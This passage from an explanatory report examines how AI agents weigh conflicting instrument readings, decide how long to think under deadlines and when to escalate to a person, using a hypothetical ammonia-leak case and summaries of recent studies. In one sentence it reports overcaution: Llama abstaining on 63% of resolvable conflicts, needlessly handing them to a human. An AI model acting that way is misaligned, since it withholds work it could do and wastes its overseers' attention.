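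Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, studied conflicts between instruments, which are closer to the ammonia case. Four detection programs labelled samples of network traffic, and a language model used their labels to classify each sample as harmless or as one of five kinds of attack. Zhang made one, two or three of the programs report the same wrong answer. The model could also abstain, which handed the case to a human analyst and counted as an error.

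When one of the four programs was wrong, accuracy fell to 64–72% for Qwen2.5-7B and 50–54% for Llama-3.1-8B. A simple vote weighted by each program's stated confidence was right in 99% of cases of the same kind. When three programs were wrong, the models almost always failed, but so would any method that relies on the programs.

The models mostly abstained instead of accepting the wrong label, and a single program that gave a wrong label with high confidence made Qwen abstain more often. The models also struggled when the programs disagreed without any interference. On 300 such samples, Llama abstained on 63%, although a vote weighted by each program's past accuracy was right at least 99% of the time. An agent that did this would wake the duty engineer over conflicts it could have settled itself. When a model did accept a false label, 95% of its explanations cited how many programs agreed,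 which is a poor way to judge a label when several programs can fail in the same way.

Other conflicts can't be settled until someone supplies a missing fact. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test called TANGLE, made up of 541 such cases. Each case gives an AI assistant notes about an invented person and a request that leaves out the fact needed to interpret the notes. In one, a written policy conflicts with an unverified verbal exception about how to file an insurance claim.

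Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, took the test, and two other models graded them out of 20. All five averaged below 15. They detected conflicts more reliably than they acted on them, and all five were weakest at requesting the missing fact. On a subset of 60 cases, adding six related but useless notes lowered the average score from 13.26 to 12.63 with one grader and from 13.35 to 12.48 with the other. The drop is small, but it supports sorting the inputs first.

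Yang and colleagues also tried fixed rules: trust the newest note, follow the majority, or rank the sources in a set order. Each rule gives an answer even when the evidence doesn't support one, and 28% of the majority votes were ties. In a more flexible method, the model first decided what was missing, then chose whether to commit to an answer, give a conditional one, ask, verify, wait or try something reversible. This helped Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4o, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's gains and losses roughly cancelled out. These cases involve routines, preferences and paperwork with no deadline, so the scores are weak evidence of error rates in an emergency. But noticing a conflict without asking the question that would settle it would be just as unhelpful at the ammonia store.

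### Testing the remedies

#### Provenance labels

The results suggest three remedies, the easiest of which is to label every input with its source. An agent needs this information to avoid double counting, but it isn't enough. Haiku had this information and still overcounted reports that shared a source. Grouping the reports under source headings barely changed the average error of the four commercial models.

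A blunter approach is to tell the model to use only the earliest report from each source. Shao and colleagues measured error as the average squared distance from the exact probability. When a source's reports were effectively copies, the instruction cut Haiku's error from 0.031 to 0.001. When the reports were independent, it raised the error from 0.014 to 0.043. It also worsened the near-perfect answers of Opus and Sol, which followed it exactly. A milder note, warning against both overcounting and undercounting, did almost no harm but helped little.

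The "count once" rule is right for the ammonia store's automatic message, which is a pure copy. Applying it to all messages from detector A's side of the building would be a mistake, since some may contain new observations. Designers should apply the rule only where software can confirm that one message merely repeats another.

Summaries also have to keep the labels. Yang and colleagues ran their cases through four memory systems, which condense long conversations for later use. The best kept the full conflict in 91.7% of cases and the worst in 46.2%. The systems often kept the facts but lost who had reported them, when, or in what context. If a summary of the night's events at the store lists only "two alarms and one normal reading", the agent can no longer tell that the two alarms were the same alarm.

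#### Independent checks

Zhang gave the models a check that the faulty programs couldn't influence. It compared the raw traffic with known examples and reported which type the sample most resembled. In one version, a fixed rule used the check to test the programs' proposed labels, and in another, a language model did. The table compares both versions with a plain majority vote, with Qwen on its own, and with a weighted vote in which the check counted as a fifth program. The ranges cover lasting and intermittent faults.

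| Who decides | No program wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | Three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 71–72% | 28–31% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no check | 100% | 64–72% | 29–34% | 7–8% |
| Weighted vote, check as fifth voter | 100% | 100% | 86–87% | 53–54% |
| Fixed rule with the check | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80–83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with the check | 100% | 100% | 91–92% | 87–88% |

The good results came mostly from the check, which was right every time on its own. A plant with a perfect check wouldn't need the other instruments, so Zhang also tested a worse one by mislabelling 5 to 30% of its examples, which lowered its accuracy to between 90% and 59%. With at most one program wrong, the fixed rule and the models then repeated the check's mistakes, even overruling four correct programs, while counting the check as a fifth vote kept accuracy at 98% or more. With two or more programs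 wrong, using the check to test the labels was still better than giving it a vote.

So before plant operators decide how much power to give a check, they need to know how often the plant's instruments fail together and what the check has in common with them. A portable gas meter would be a poor check on detector A if a technician had calibrated both with the same faulty gas cylinder. The experiment used a 2017 laboratory dataset and small models, and it didn't test the check on new kinds of attack. A check built on old examples might also have trouble with a new type of leak.

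#### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

Zhang's results also support giving the final calculation to an ordinary program. The fixed rule matched or beat the language models unless three of the four programs were wrong. In an earlier version of the system, the models accepted a false label in 307 cases where the check had indicated the right one, and in 88% of those cases the model's explanation cited the check as support for the false label. The fixed rule used the same number and never accepted a false label. A revised prompt that stated the check's result in plain words, such as "supports" or "not supported", raised the models' accuracy to at least 94%, but Zhang wrote it after seeing the failures and treats the improvement as a hypothesis.

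Statistical programs have weaknesses too. One of Zhang's methods estimated each program's reliability from how often it agreed with the others. When two programs kept making the same mistake, the method rated them as the reliable ones. Tests against known answers give safer reliability figures, but even those go out of date if an instrument breaks later.

In *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (Wu, 2025), a Bayesian program first diagnoses a machine fault from vibration data, and a language model that also receives charts can overrule it. Wu reports accuracy more than 28 percentage points above the baseline models, but on simulated data. The gain may come from the extra evidence in the charts instead of better weighing of the evidence.

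For the ammonia store, it is sensible to have the language model read free text and state what each input reports, while a program calculates the odds. The model then can't turn 20% into 88% through bad arithmetic. It could still cause that error by listing the automatic message as an independent report, so the system that sends the message should label it with detector A's identity. The program can only use the kinds of input its designers planned for. If the guard reports a hissing pipe and the program has no likelihood ratio for that, the agent should flag that the 20% leaves out important evidence.

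### Updating as inputs mount

Bayes' rule lets the agent update its odds without starting again. The agent can store the current odds and a list of the inputs it has counted, with their sources, then multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio when a new input arrives.

Repeated readings need the same care as copied messages. If detector A has jammed, it may signal an alarm every minute, but ten such alarms are still one piece of evidence. A changed reading, such as detector B switching from normal to alarm, is new evidence. If detector B can give only those two readings, it alarms in 61% of leaks and 2.5% of the time otherwise, a likelihood ratio of 24.4. The simplest approach is to replace detector B's old factor of 0.4 with 24.4, so that the agent doesn't count the same detector twice. The odds of a leak rise to 14.9, or a 94% chance.

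The agent should still keep the old reading, because the change between readings may show when gas reached detector B. Readings become weaker evidence as they age, since a leak could have started after a normal reading taken an hour ago. But an agent shouldn't discard its history just because its interpretation has changed. The software in one of Uber's test cars made that mistake in 2018.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. The software then classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a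 bicycle, but never as a pedestrian.

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the path it had tracked and treated her as a new object. Without that path, it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It predicted either that she would stay still or that she would continue along the next lane. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber's engineers had designed it to do because of false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

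The software could have predicted the danger without classifying the pedestrian, because a vehicle, bicycle or person moving steadily towards the car's lane will probably enter it. The evidence conflicted about what she was but not about how she was moving, and the software discarded its record of her movement whenever it reclassified her. This was one of several failures, and the NTSB gave the probable cause as the inattention of the safety driver, who was looking at her phone. It also faulted Uber's safety management.

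The ammonia agent would make the same mistake if it went back to 2% each time its favoured explanation changed from a leak to a faulty detector to a sensor test. Whichever explanation is correct, detector A raised an alarm and detector B gave a normal reading. The agent should keep both readings, with their times and sources, and use the whole record to work out how probable each explanation is.

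## How long to think before acting

The agent at the ammonia store faces a 20% chance of a leak. It could act now, or it could keep thinking, for example by rereading the text sent in the site manager's name or looking for a pattern in the night's readings. Any leak would continue to do harm in the meantime, so the agent needs a rule for when to stop thinking.

An agent should stop thinking and act when no further step of thought has benefits that outweigh its drawbacks. This standard rule comes from rational metareasoning, a theory of how to reason about reasoning that the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out in 1991. The theory treats each step of thought, such as a check or a calculation, as an action with benefits and drawbacks. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the theory to language models and states this stopping rule.

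### What another minute costs

A step of thought is useful only if it might lead the agent to a better action. Its net value is:

net value = expected value of the action chosen after the step − expected value of the action the agent would have taken without it − cost of the delay

The agent judges both actions by what it knows after the step. *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics* (2011) explains that an agent can treat the loss from the delay as a separate term like this only under certain assumptions. These assumptions hold in the illustrative ammonia case, where harm grows at a steady rate.

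A leak does €100,000 of harm a minute with the valve open and €20,000 with it closed, so leaving the valve open during a leak adds €80,000 a minute. At a 20% chance of a leak, each minute of thought before closing the valve has an expected cost of 0.2 × €80,000, or €16,000, which is more than the €10,000 it costs to close the valve.

The only benefit of thinking first is that the agent might avoid closing the valve needlessly. If thinking could reveal with certainty whether there is a leak, it would save 10 in the 80% of cases with no leak, or 8 on average. Thirty seconds of thought, at 16 a minute, loses the same amount. Real thinking is less reliable, so the agent should stop sooner.

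Further thinking is useful only if it could change what the agent does. Suppose an agent mistakes the automatic message for a new alarm and so believes that a leak is 88% likely. Finding this mistake could change its decision about a full shutdown. But if the agent should close the valve whether a leak is 20% or 88% likely, it should do so before looking for the mistake.

Closing the valve also reduces the expected loss from further delay. With the valve closed, waiting another minute to shut down the store adds an expected loss of 0.2 × 20, or 4. So the agent should close the valve first and then think about the shutdown. The expected loss from delay also depends on the evidence. If detector B switched to alarm and raised the chance of a leak to 94%, a minute of thought with the valve open would add an expected loss of about 75.

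The rule is harder to apply when one step of thought leads to others. *Learning to select computations* (2017) uses the example of choosing which cities to evacuate because of a tornado. Evacuating a city does some harm, as does failing to evacuate one that the tornado then damages. The full value of a step includes the benefit of the later steps it makes possible, weighed against the time they take. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) notes that computing this value exactly is usually infeasible. Programs can approximate it by treating the next step as the last, but this makes them stop too early when two checks are useful only in combination.

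Deciding how long to think is a form of metareasoning, and it takes time too. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) warns that even perfect metareasoning can do worse than none, because an agent that already reasons well may reach the same answer with less computation if it skips that step. Engineers can avoid much of this delay by working out limits before an emergency, such as the 30 seconds above, and putting them in a timer.

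### Having an answer ready

An agent needs a usable answer when time runs out. An anytime algorithm finds one quickly and improves it for as long as the algorithm runs. A route planner, for example, might find any passable road first and then look for shorter ones. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy described anytime algorithms in 1988, and Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein later studied how a program should monitor and control them. According to *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, combining an anytime algorithm with a simple form of metareasoning lets an agent behave well in real time.

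If a deadline interrupts a language model that reasons before answering, the model may have produced several pages of reasoning and no decision. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, cut off a reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, when its time ran out in simple video games. It scored 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning, scored 0.39. A designer could ask the model to state a provisional decision first and then revise it, so that an interruption would still leave something to act on.

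### When the better answer arrives too late

If an agent misses a hard deadline, the fallback action runs and the agent's answer is worth nothing, however good it is. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) measured this effect in simulated laboratories. A model had to decide whether to accept a sample of optical fibre or of tiny semiconductor particles after one, three or five noisy measurements. Accepting a good sample earned 1, accepting a bad one lost 1, and rejecting a sample lost only a tiny handling charge. The fallback action was to reject. An ordinary program could calculate the exact probability that a sample was good, so the researchers knew the best decision in every case.

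They scored the action that ran instead of the answer the model gave. Call the model's answer a, its arrival time L, the deadline s and the fallback action f. The executed action A(s) is then:

- a, if the answer is valid and L ≤ s
- f, otherwise

The model's value at that deadline, J(s), is the average value of A(s) over many decisions.

Measuring a model's speed and quality separately and multiplying them can overestimate how much the model helps. Suppose its answers are better than the fallback by 0.2 on average, and half of them arrive in time. Multiplying gives a benefit of 0.1. But if the on-time answers are better by 0.05 and the late ones by 0.35, the actual benefit is half of 0.05, or 0.025. The estimate is four times too high because the model is slowest on the cases where its answer would help most.

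The size of this error depends on the covariance between punctuality and value, meaning how far the two rise and fall together. If all answers are valid:

error = share on time × share late × (average value of late answers − average value of on-time answers)

In the example, the error is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075, the difference between 0.1 and 0.025. The error is zero if every answer arrives in time or if none does.

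Barazandeh and colleagues tested this mainly on Claude Haiku 5.5, using a fast mode that answers directly and a thinking mode that can reason first. Without a deadline, thinking cut regret, the average value lost compared with the best decision, from 0.268 to 0.057 over 1,200 decisions. Most of the fast mode's regret came from requesting more work on samples it should have accepted, when no time was left for that work. Thinking therefore helped partly by taking the lack of time into account. Raising the thinking effort above the lowest setting brought no detectable improvement.

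A short deadline removed most of the benefit of thinking. In a separate test where the model could only accept or reject, thinking was worth 0.123 more than fast mode when the model had 60 seconds, but only 0.005 more when it had 2.1 seconds. To find out why, the researchers collected answers to another 1,200 decisions, recorded when each answer arrived, and then applied the 2.1-second deadline to those times.

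| Claude Haiku 5.5, 2.1-second deadline | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on time | 96% | 45% |
| Average value of on-time answers | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Average value of late answers | 0.044 | 0.251 |
| Value predicted from speed and quality separately | 0.048 | 0.047 |
| Value delivered | 0.048 | 0.023 |

In thinking mode, late answers were worth about five times as much as on-time ones, and the model had chosen not to think in 96% of the on-time answers. The predicted values, which compare similar decisions, make the two modes look equal, but thinking mode delivered less than half as much value as the other mode. The late answers may also have been more valuable because of the cases they dealt with, and the study can't separate this from the effect of thinking.

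A repeat with 300 new decisions found a similar overestimate, but this time thinking seemed to do slightly better than fast mode. That difference could have been chance, so it is unclear which mode is better at 2.1 seconds. The direction of the error also depends on the fallback action. When the researchers rescored the same answers as if a late answer led to accepting the sample, the separate figures understated thinking's advantage at deadlines of 4 and 6 seconds.

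Whether an answer meets its deadline also depends on when the clock starts. In most of the tests, it started when the system sent its request to the model. In one, it started when the measurement became available. Preparing and spacing out the requests in that test took a median of 4.6 seconds, and almost every answer in both modes missed the 2.1-second deadline. Since gas spreads while software prepares a request, plant engineers should measure the whole delay from the detector's reading to the valve's movement.

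These were synthetic tasks with a single decision each, and an exact calculation would have solved them without a language model. The main results also didn't clearly carry over to a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which showed no detectable improvement from thinking and no detectable effect of the deadline. Sonnet's regret was only 0.062 in fast mode, which may have left little to improve, but the study couldn't rule out differences of a few hundredths.

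A stronger model still has this problem on hard decisions. In a smaller comparison, the researchers selected hard cases, where two simple rules of thumb both failed. Claude Opus 5.5 chose correctly in 88% of them, but its median response time was 7.8 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds on easy cases. Within 2.1 seconds, no model delivered more than 0.044 out of a possible 0.422 on the hard cases. Only 2.5% of ordinary cases were this hard, but an agent in an emergency may meet hard cases more often.

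### When many requests arrive together

An agent that is fast in a test with little traffic may be slow in an emergency because other agents are using the same server. Barazandeh and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on one graphics processor and sent it bursts of simultaneous requests with a 45-second deadline.

| Thinking mode | 8 requests at once | 56 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
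| Answers on time | 79.2% | 1.4% |
| Average arrival time | 39 seconds | 87 seconds |
| Speed of each answer, tokens per second | 35.8 | 17.4 |
| Total server output, tokens per second | 140 | 438 |

An operator who looked only at total output would think the server was doing three times as well, even though almost none of the answers that used thinking arrived in time. The fast answers were seven tokens long and all met the deadline at both loads.

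An emergency could easily produce such a burst, because one gas leak may set off many detectors and wake every agent on the site in the same second. Normal operation wouldn't reveal the weakness. The researchers used bursts because running 56 simulated laboratories at once, with agents that didn't think before acting, hadn't fully loaded the processor. The exact percentages apply to one model on one processor, and a larger system would reach its limit later. The plant could also reserve some capacity for the agent that controls the valve.

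### Whether models notice time passing

To apply the stopping rule, an agent has to know how much time it has used. The text that a language model reads shows how many seconds have passed only if it includes clock readings.

Models associate longer texts with longer writing times. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed six open models pairs of answers and asked which had taken longer to generate. Without further hints, the models were right 67 to 92% of the time. But judging two finished texts is easier than keeping track of time during a task.

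*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested how language models negotiate against a deadline. Two copies of a model had 4 to 6 minutes to agree on a job offer, including salary and holidays. Each message used up as much time as a person would take to say it at 150 words a minute. GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations when the researchers stated the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when every message also gave the remaining seconds.

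The model closed 98 to 100% of deals when it had a limit of five to nine turns instead of a time limit, so it could negotiate well enough. This comparison doesn't prove that poor timekeeping caused the failures, because counting turns is simpler than estimating seconds and long messages don't use up more of a turn limit. Only five of the ten model comparisons showed a statistically significant benefit from the countdown, and all the models tested are now old. The study didn't include human negotiators for comparison, so we don't know how well people would do after hearing the limit only once.

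Wang and colleagues also built a game called BombRush, in which a model searches a grid of 64 squares for a bomb. Every word of its reasoning uses up simulated time. When the bomb stayed in place, the four models succeeded in 78 to 96% of games and rarely ran out of time. When it moved and they had to spend a turn to locate it, they succeeded in 66 to 90% of games and ran out of time in 10 to 30%. Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B wrote less per step as the countdown fell, but Qwen2.5-72B, which already wrote little, hardly changed.

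BombRush displays the remaining time at every step, so it shows that some models respond to a clock but doesn't test whether they can keep time without one. The simulated time per token also differed for each model. QwQ wrote about 2,600 tokens per step, which took about 13 simulated seconds at its rate of 0.005 seconds per token. At Llama's rate of 0.042, the same step would have taken about 110 of the 300 seconds available. QwQ's 96% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how a slow reasoner would cope with a real bomb.

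Other tests place the model in a world that changes while it thinks. *Gaia2* (2026) gives agents everyday tasks with apps such as email and shopping. It runs on a simulation platform described in *ARE* (2025), where new events arrive whether or not the agent has finished. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the best overall score, 42%, but failed on the time-sensitive tasks. Barazandeh and colleagues note that models did worse on these tasks at higher effort.

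Newer models have the same difficulty. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced RealtimeBench, which has 180 tasks in six types of video game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. It compared GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that chooses from a list of possible actions in about half a second. When the game was paused during each response, GPT-6.1 Sol did better in five of the six types. When the game kept running, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

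Being fast wasn't enough either. StartLux 27B had the highest average, at only 16.62, and it was slower than Jev. Agents in these games need to choose quickly and well, and researchers have tried several ways to help them do both.

### Showing the remaining time

The simplest remedy is to put the remaining time in every input. This requires no new model, and it raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's success rate from 4% to 32% in the negotiations. Sehgal and colleagues also tried alternatives, including telling the model to estimate the elapsed and remaining time itself before each move. The best way to present time differed between models.

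| Share of negotiations that ended in a deal | Limit stated once | Remaining time shown | Told to track time itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 24% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 35% | 14% |

Tracking time helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than a real countdown did, but it didn't help GPT-5-mini. In another test, the models saw the original limit at every turn but not how much time was left. This helped two of the models somewhat but didn't help GPT-5-mini.

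For GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a short reminder that the deadline was approaching and to act urgently worked better than the countdown. Apparently, a prompt to act on the deadline helped the model more than the exact number of seconds left.

Such a push is more dangerous at a chemical plant. These negotiations were scored mainly by whether the two sides agreed in time, so any pressure to agree improved the result. An agent at the ammonia store can also do harm by acting, and constant urging might make it shut the store down over a false alarm. A countdown tells the agent how much time is left, which it can weigh against the harm a mistake would do. Adding the loss for each minute, such as the 16 for the open valve, would be better still, although none of these studies tested that.

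### Running a fast and a slow process together

Showing a slow model the time doesn't make it faster. Wen and colleagues' system, AgileThinker, runs two models at once. At the start of a plan, the slow model takes a snapshot of the game and reasons from it while the game continues. Near the end of each step, the fast model reads the latest state of the game and the slow model's unfinished reasoning, then chooses an action. This lets the fast model use the slow model's strategy while correcting for whatever has changed since the snapshot.

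AgileThinker, which combines the fast and slow models, held up better than either model alone in three games, one of which was about crossing a busy road. As the games became harder, the fast model's score fell from 0.89 to 0.15, and AgileThinker's from 0.88 to 0.50. As the time per step shrank, the slow model's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05, and AgileThinker's from 0.90 to 0.58. The designers still had to decide how much of each step's time to give the fast model, and the best share differed between games.

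Most of these tests measured time by the number of tokens the models produced. In a test that used real time, AgileThinker again won all three games, scoring 0.88 in the road game against 0.24 for the fast model and 0.12 for the slow one. But each step lasted six minutes, much longer than an agent could leave the ammonia valve open. The fast model also has to read the slow model's reasoning, which many commercial providers hide.

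AgileThinker did much worse in a later study, *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026). This version used a small model with 4 billion parameters and had 50 to 400 tokens per step, compared with 4,000 to 32,000 in Wen and colleagues' study. On unfamiliar tasks in the two games used for training, it earned only 18% of the possible reward on average. AgileThinker may need capable models and fairly generous time limits to work well.

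Barazandeh and colleagues tried a simpler combination, sending each decision to the fast and thinking modes at the same time. Their system used the thinking answer if it arrived in time, the fast answer if only that one did, and the fallback action if both were late. In a replay of recorded answers, this beat the better single mode by 0.0077 per decision, at 1.78 times the cost of thinking alone. A live test was inconclusive. On a shared server, replacing most of the other fast requests with thinking ones delayed the fast answers by only 0.15 seconds, so the combination probably won't delay the fast answer much.

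This arrangement suits the ammonia store because closing the valve and shutting down the store are separate decisions. A fast process, such as a conventional controller, can close the valve while a slower one evaluates whether to shut down the store.

### Learning under a live clock

Developers usually train language models on tasks that wait for an answer, so the training doesn't penalize slow answers. Schneider and colleagues trained a small model on Frogger and Snake without pausing the games while it thought. If it hadn't chosen an action by the end of a step, the game continued without one.

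They also inserted new observations in the middle of the model's reasoning, so that it could revise its decision before acting on outdated information. During training, they ran the clock slowly at first and then sped it up, which gave the model time to learn the game before it had to act quickly.

A model trained without a clock earned an average reward of 0.02 at the fastest speed on the Snake tasks used in training. Training in the running game raised this to 0.55, adding new observations raised it to 0.60, and adding the gradual speed-up raised it to 0.85. The new observations helped more at a slower speed, raising the reward from 0.56 to 0.94, presumably because the model had time to use them. On an unfamiliar Snake task at the fastest speed, the reward rose from 0.01 to 0.60.

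The trained models also failed in different ways. These are the results for an unfamiliar version of Frogger at the fastest speed:

| How the model learned | Failed by not acting in time | Failed by acting wrongly | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a clock | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| With a fixed limit on thinking | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| With a live clock and both further techniques | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

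A fixed limit, like the timer proposed for the ammonia store, prevented failures to act but made wrong actions common. It cut off thinking just as early when the frog was safe as when a car was about to hit it, whereas the model trained with all three techniques had learned to vary how long it thought. A plant that uses a fixed limit should therefore reserve it for an action that does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary, such as closing the valve.

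Pan and colleagues improved a fast model, Jev, without retraining it. Their method, TORSI, uses GPT-6.1 Sol as Jev's teacher. Jev first plays in real time. The teacher then studies Jev's failures, tries other moves from saved positions with the game paused, and writes instructions. Jev tries these in real time, and the teacher revises them. The system adopts new instructions only if they raise the score on separate tasks. The teacher takes no part in the final evaluation games.

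Two rounds raised Jev's average from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six types of game. The practice was essential to these gains. After one round, instructions based only on a study of past failures left the score at 13.08, while instructions that both teacher and student had tested raised it to 19.35. The same instructions helped three other models on average, although one got worse at two of the games. Jev's final score was still low, at 24 out of 100, and Pan and colleagues didn't test the instructions on new types of game.

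Emergency planners write procedures after an accident and then hold drills. These results suggest that an agent's written instructions also need testing in drills that run at the speed of a real event.

### From games to emergencies

The games show that a slow model can lose to a weaker but faster one, and that an agent can act on outdated information. Both problems would also arise at a plant, but the scores don't apply there because the games leave out much of what makes an emergency difficult. In RealtimeBench, the agent gets an accurate description of the game, with no contradictory detectors or false messages, and it can lose thousands of times and start again.

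The training methods depend on control over the environment. Schneider and colleagues had to control the speed of the game, which isn't possible in the physical world. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that saved positions may be unavailable where actions are physical or irreversible. A plant could train its agent in a simulator, but the agent would then learn the simulator's timing, including any mistakes in it.

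In another respect, the games are harsher than the ammonia store. Delays of less than a second count against the agent, and it usually can't slow the danger down to gain time to think. The table converts response times from the studies into expected costs at the store while the valve is open, in thousands of euros. The studies used different tasks, so the table compares only delays, not the quality of the answers.

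| Response | Time taken | Cost at 16 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, fast mode (median) | 0.9 seconds | 0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, thinking mode (median) | 2.1 seconds | 0.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol in RealtimeBench (mean) | 19 seconds | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B thinking, 8 requests at once (mean) | 39 seconds | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B thinking, 56 requests at once (mean) | 87 seconds | 23.3 |
| One step of AgileThinker in real time | 6 minutes | 96 |

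A 19-second response is disastrous in Mario. At the store, it costs about €5,000 with the valve open and about €1,300 with it closed. A plant can therefore use a slow, capable model for the shutdown decision, but it should close the valve without waiting for the model's answer. Even perfect thinking before closing the valve could save only 8 on average, and more thought about the same four inputs would be far from perfect.

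Other emergencies leave no time for a language model. The Cruise robotaxi had 0.78 seconds to brake, and even Haiku's fast mode would usually have taken longer. A conventional controller has to make decisions that fast, and a language model can at most help with what happens next.

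## Acting, waiting or calling a person

When more thought is no longer worth the delay, the agent has to use the estimate it has. At the ammonia store, the estimate is a 20% chance of a leak, or 88% if the agent mistakes the automatic message for a second alarm. The agent can act on its own judgement, wait for more evidence, or call a person.

An agent should call a person when its own decision is too likely to be wrong. The threshold depends on how bad an error would be, how valuable the person's time is, and how much harm would occur before the person answers.

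### The escalation threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate*, derive the threshold from two costs. An agent that asks a person always pays the cost of asking. An agent that acts pays the cost of an error only if it is wrong. If p is its probability of being right, asking is cheaper when:

cost of asking < (1 − p) × cost of an error

The agent should therefore ask whenever p is below this threshold:

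threshold = 1 − cost of asking ÷ cost of an error

If an error is four times as bad as asking a person, the agent should act on its own only when its chance of being right is above 75%. If an error is fifty times as bad, the threshold is 98%. Poor calibration shifts the threshold in practice. In the first case, an agent that overrates its chance of being right by 10 percentage points will act on its own whenever its true chance is above 65%.

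The formula leaves out the harm that builds up while the agent waits for an answer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju don't include this, but it is easy to add as a further cost of asking:

threshold = 1 − (cost of asking + expected cost of the delay) ÷ cost of an error

Suppose that asking a person carries a loss of 1 and an error carries a loss of 4. If the delay adds an expected loss of 1, the confidence needed to act without asking falls from 75% to 50%. If the delay adds 3, the threshold is zero and the agent should never ask. So a fast-growing emergency can justify acting on quite weak evidence, which is an uncomfortable result. A holding action such as closing a valve reduces the loss from delay and raises the threshold again.

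The formula also assumes that the person is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) replaces the 1 with the person's probability of being right and includes added waiting time in the penalty for asking. If the person is right 90% of the time, the 75% threshold drops to 65%.

### Comparing the options at the ammonia store

In the illustrative ammonia case, a leak that runs until the day shift arrives costs 30 times as much as a needless shutdown. Because these costs are so unequal, the choice is clearer if we compare the expected cost of every option (in thousands of euros), including the full shutdown that the plan reserves for the engineer.

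| Option | Cost if there is a leak | Cost if there is none | Expected cost at 20% | Expected cost at 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing until the day shift | 12,000 | 0 | 2,400 | 10,560 |
| Shut down at once | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Call the engineer, valve open | 801 | 1 | 161 | 705 |
| Close the valve and call | 491 | 11 | 107 | 433 |

When a leak is 20% likely, closing the valve and calling has the lowest average loss, at 107. If the agent counts one message twice, it mistakenly puts the likelihood at 88%, and an immediate shutdown looks best. Shutting the store down would lose 400, so the mistake would add 293 to the average loss. The rule that only the engineer may order a shutdown prevents the agent from acting on this mistake. When a leak really is 88% likely, the rule adds an average of 33 to the loss, which is small compared with 293.

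The best option changes from closing the valve and calling a person to shutting down when the chance of a leak reaches about 81%. The extended formula gives the same threshold. At that probability, closing the valve and calling costs 11, and the 4-minute delay adds an expected cost of about 65. The total is 19% of the 400 that a needless shutdown would cost. Without the delay term, the threshold would be 97%. With the valve open, the delay's higher expected cost lowers the threshold to 50%.

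These figures assume that the engineer answers in 4 minutes. If she takes T minutes, the expected costs at 20% are:

call with the valve open: 1 + 0.2 × (100T + 400) = 81 + 20T

close the valve and call: 11 + 0.2 × (20T + 400) = 91 + 4T

Closing the valve is worth the 10 it costs only if she would take longer than about 37 seconds to answer. If the agent had no valve to close, an immediate shutdown would become the cheapest option once the wait passed about 16 minutes. Closing the valve extends that to about 77 minutes.

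But nobody should plan to wait 77 minutes, because that figure is an average over many nights. On the one night in five with a leak, waiting that long would cause about 1,500 of harm.

Oddly, the example also seems to imply that the agent should phone the engineer every night, even when both detectors read normal. It counts a call as a loss of only 1, so calling beats doing nothing until morning whenever the chance of a leak is above about 0.01%, and with both detectors normal the chance is still about 0.08%. But this comparison ignores that an agent that doesn't call now can still call when a detector alarms. The example also treats the loss from a call as fixed, when an engineer who gets a pointless call every night will eventually answer more slowly or stop listening, so each call makes the next one less useful.

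### Where language models set the threshold

A language model that can choose between acting and asking has a threshold for doing so, even if no one set it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold in eight models from four families. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. The correct answers came from records of real human decisions.

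Each model made a prediction, then saw that prediction and chose whether to implement it or hand the case to a person. Most cases included an accuracy signal, such as a statement that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The researchers varied this figure to measure how confident a model had to be before it acted.

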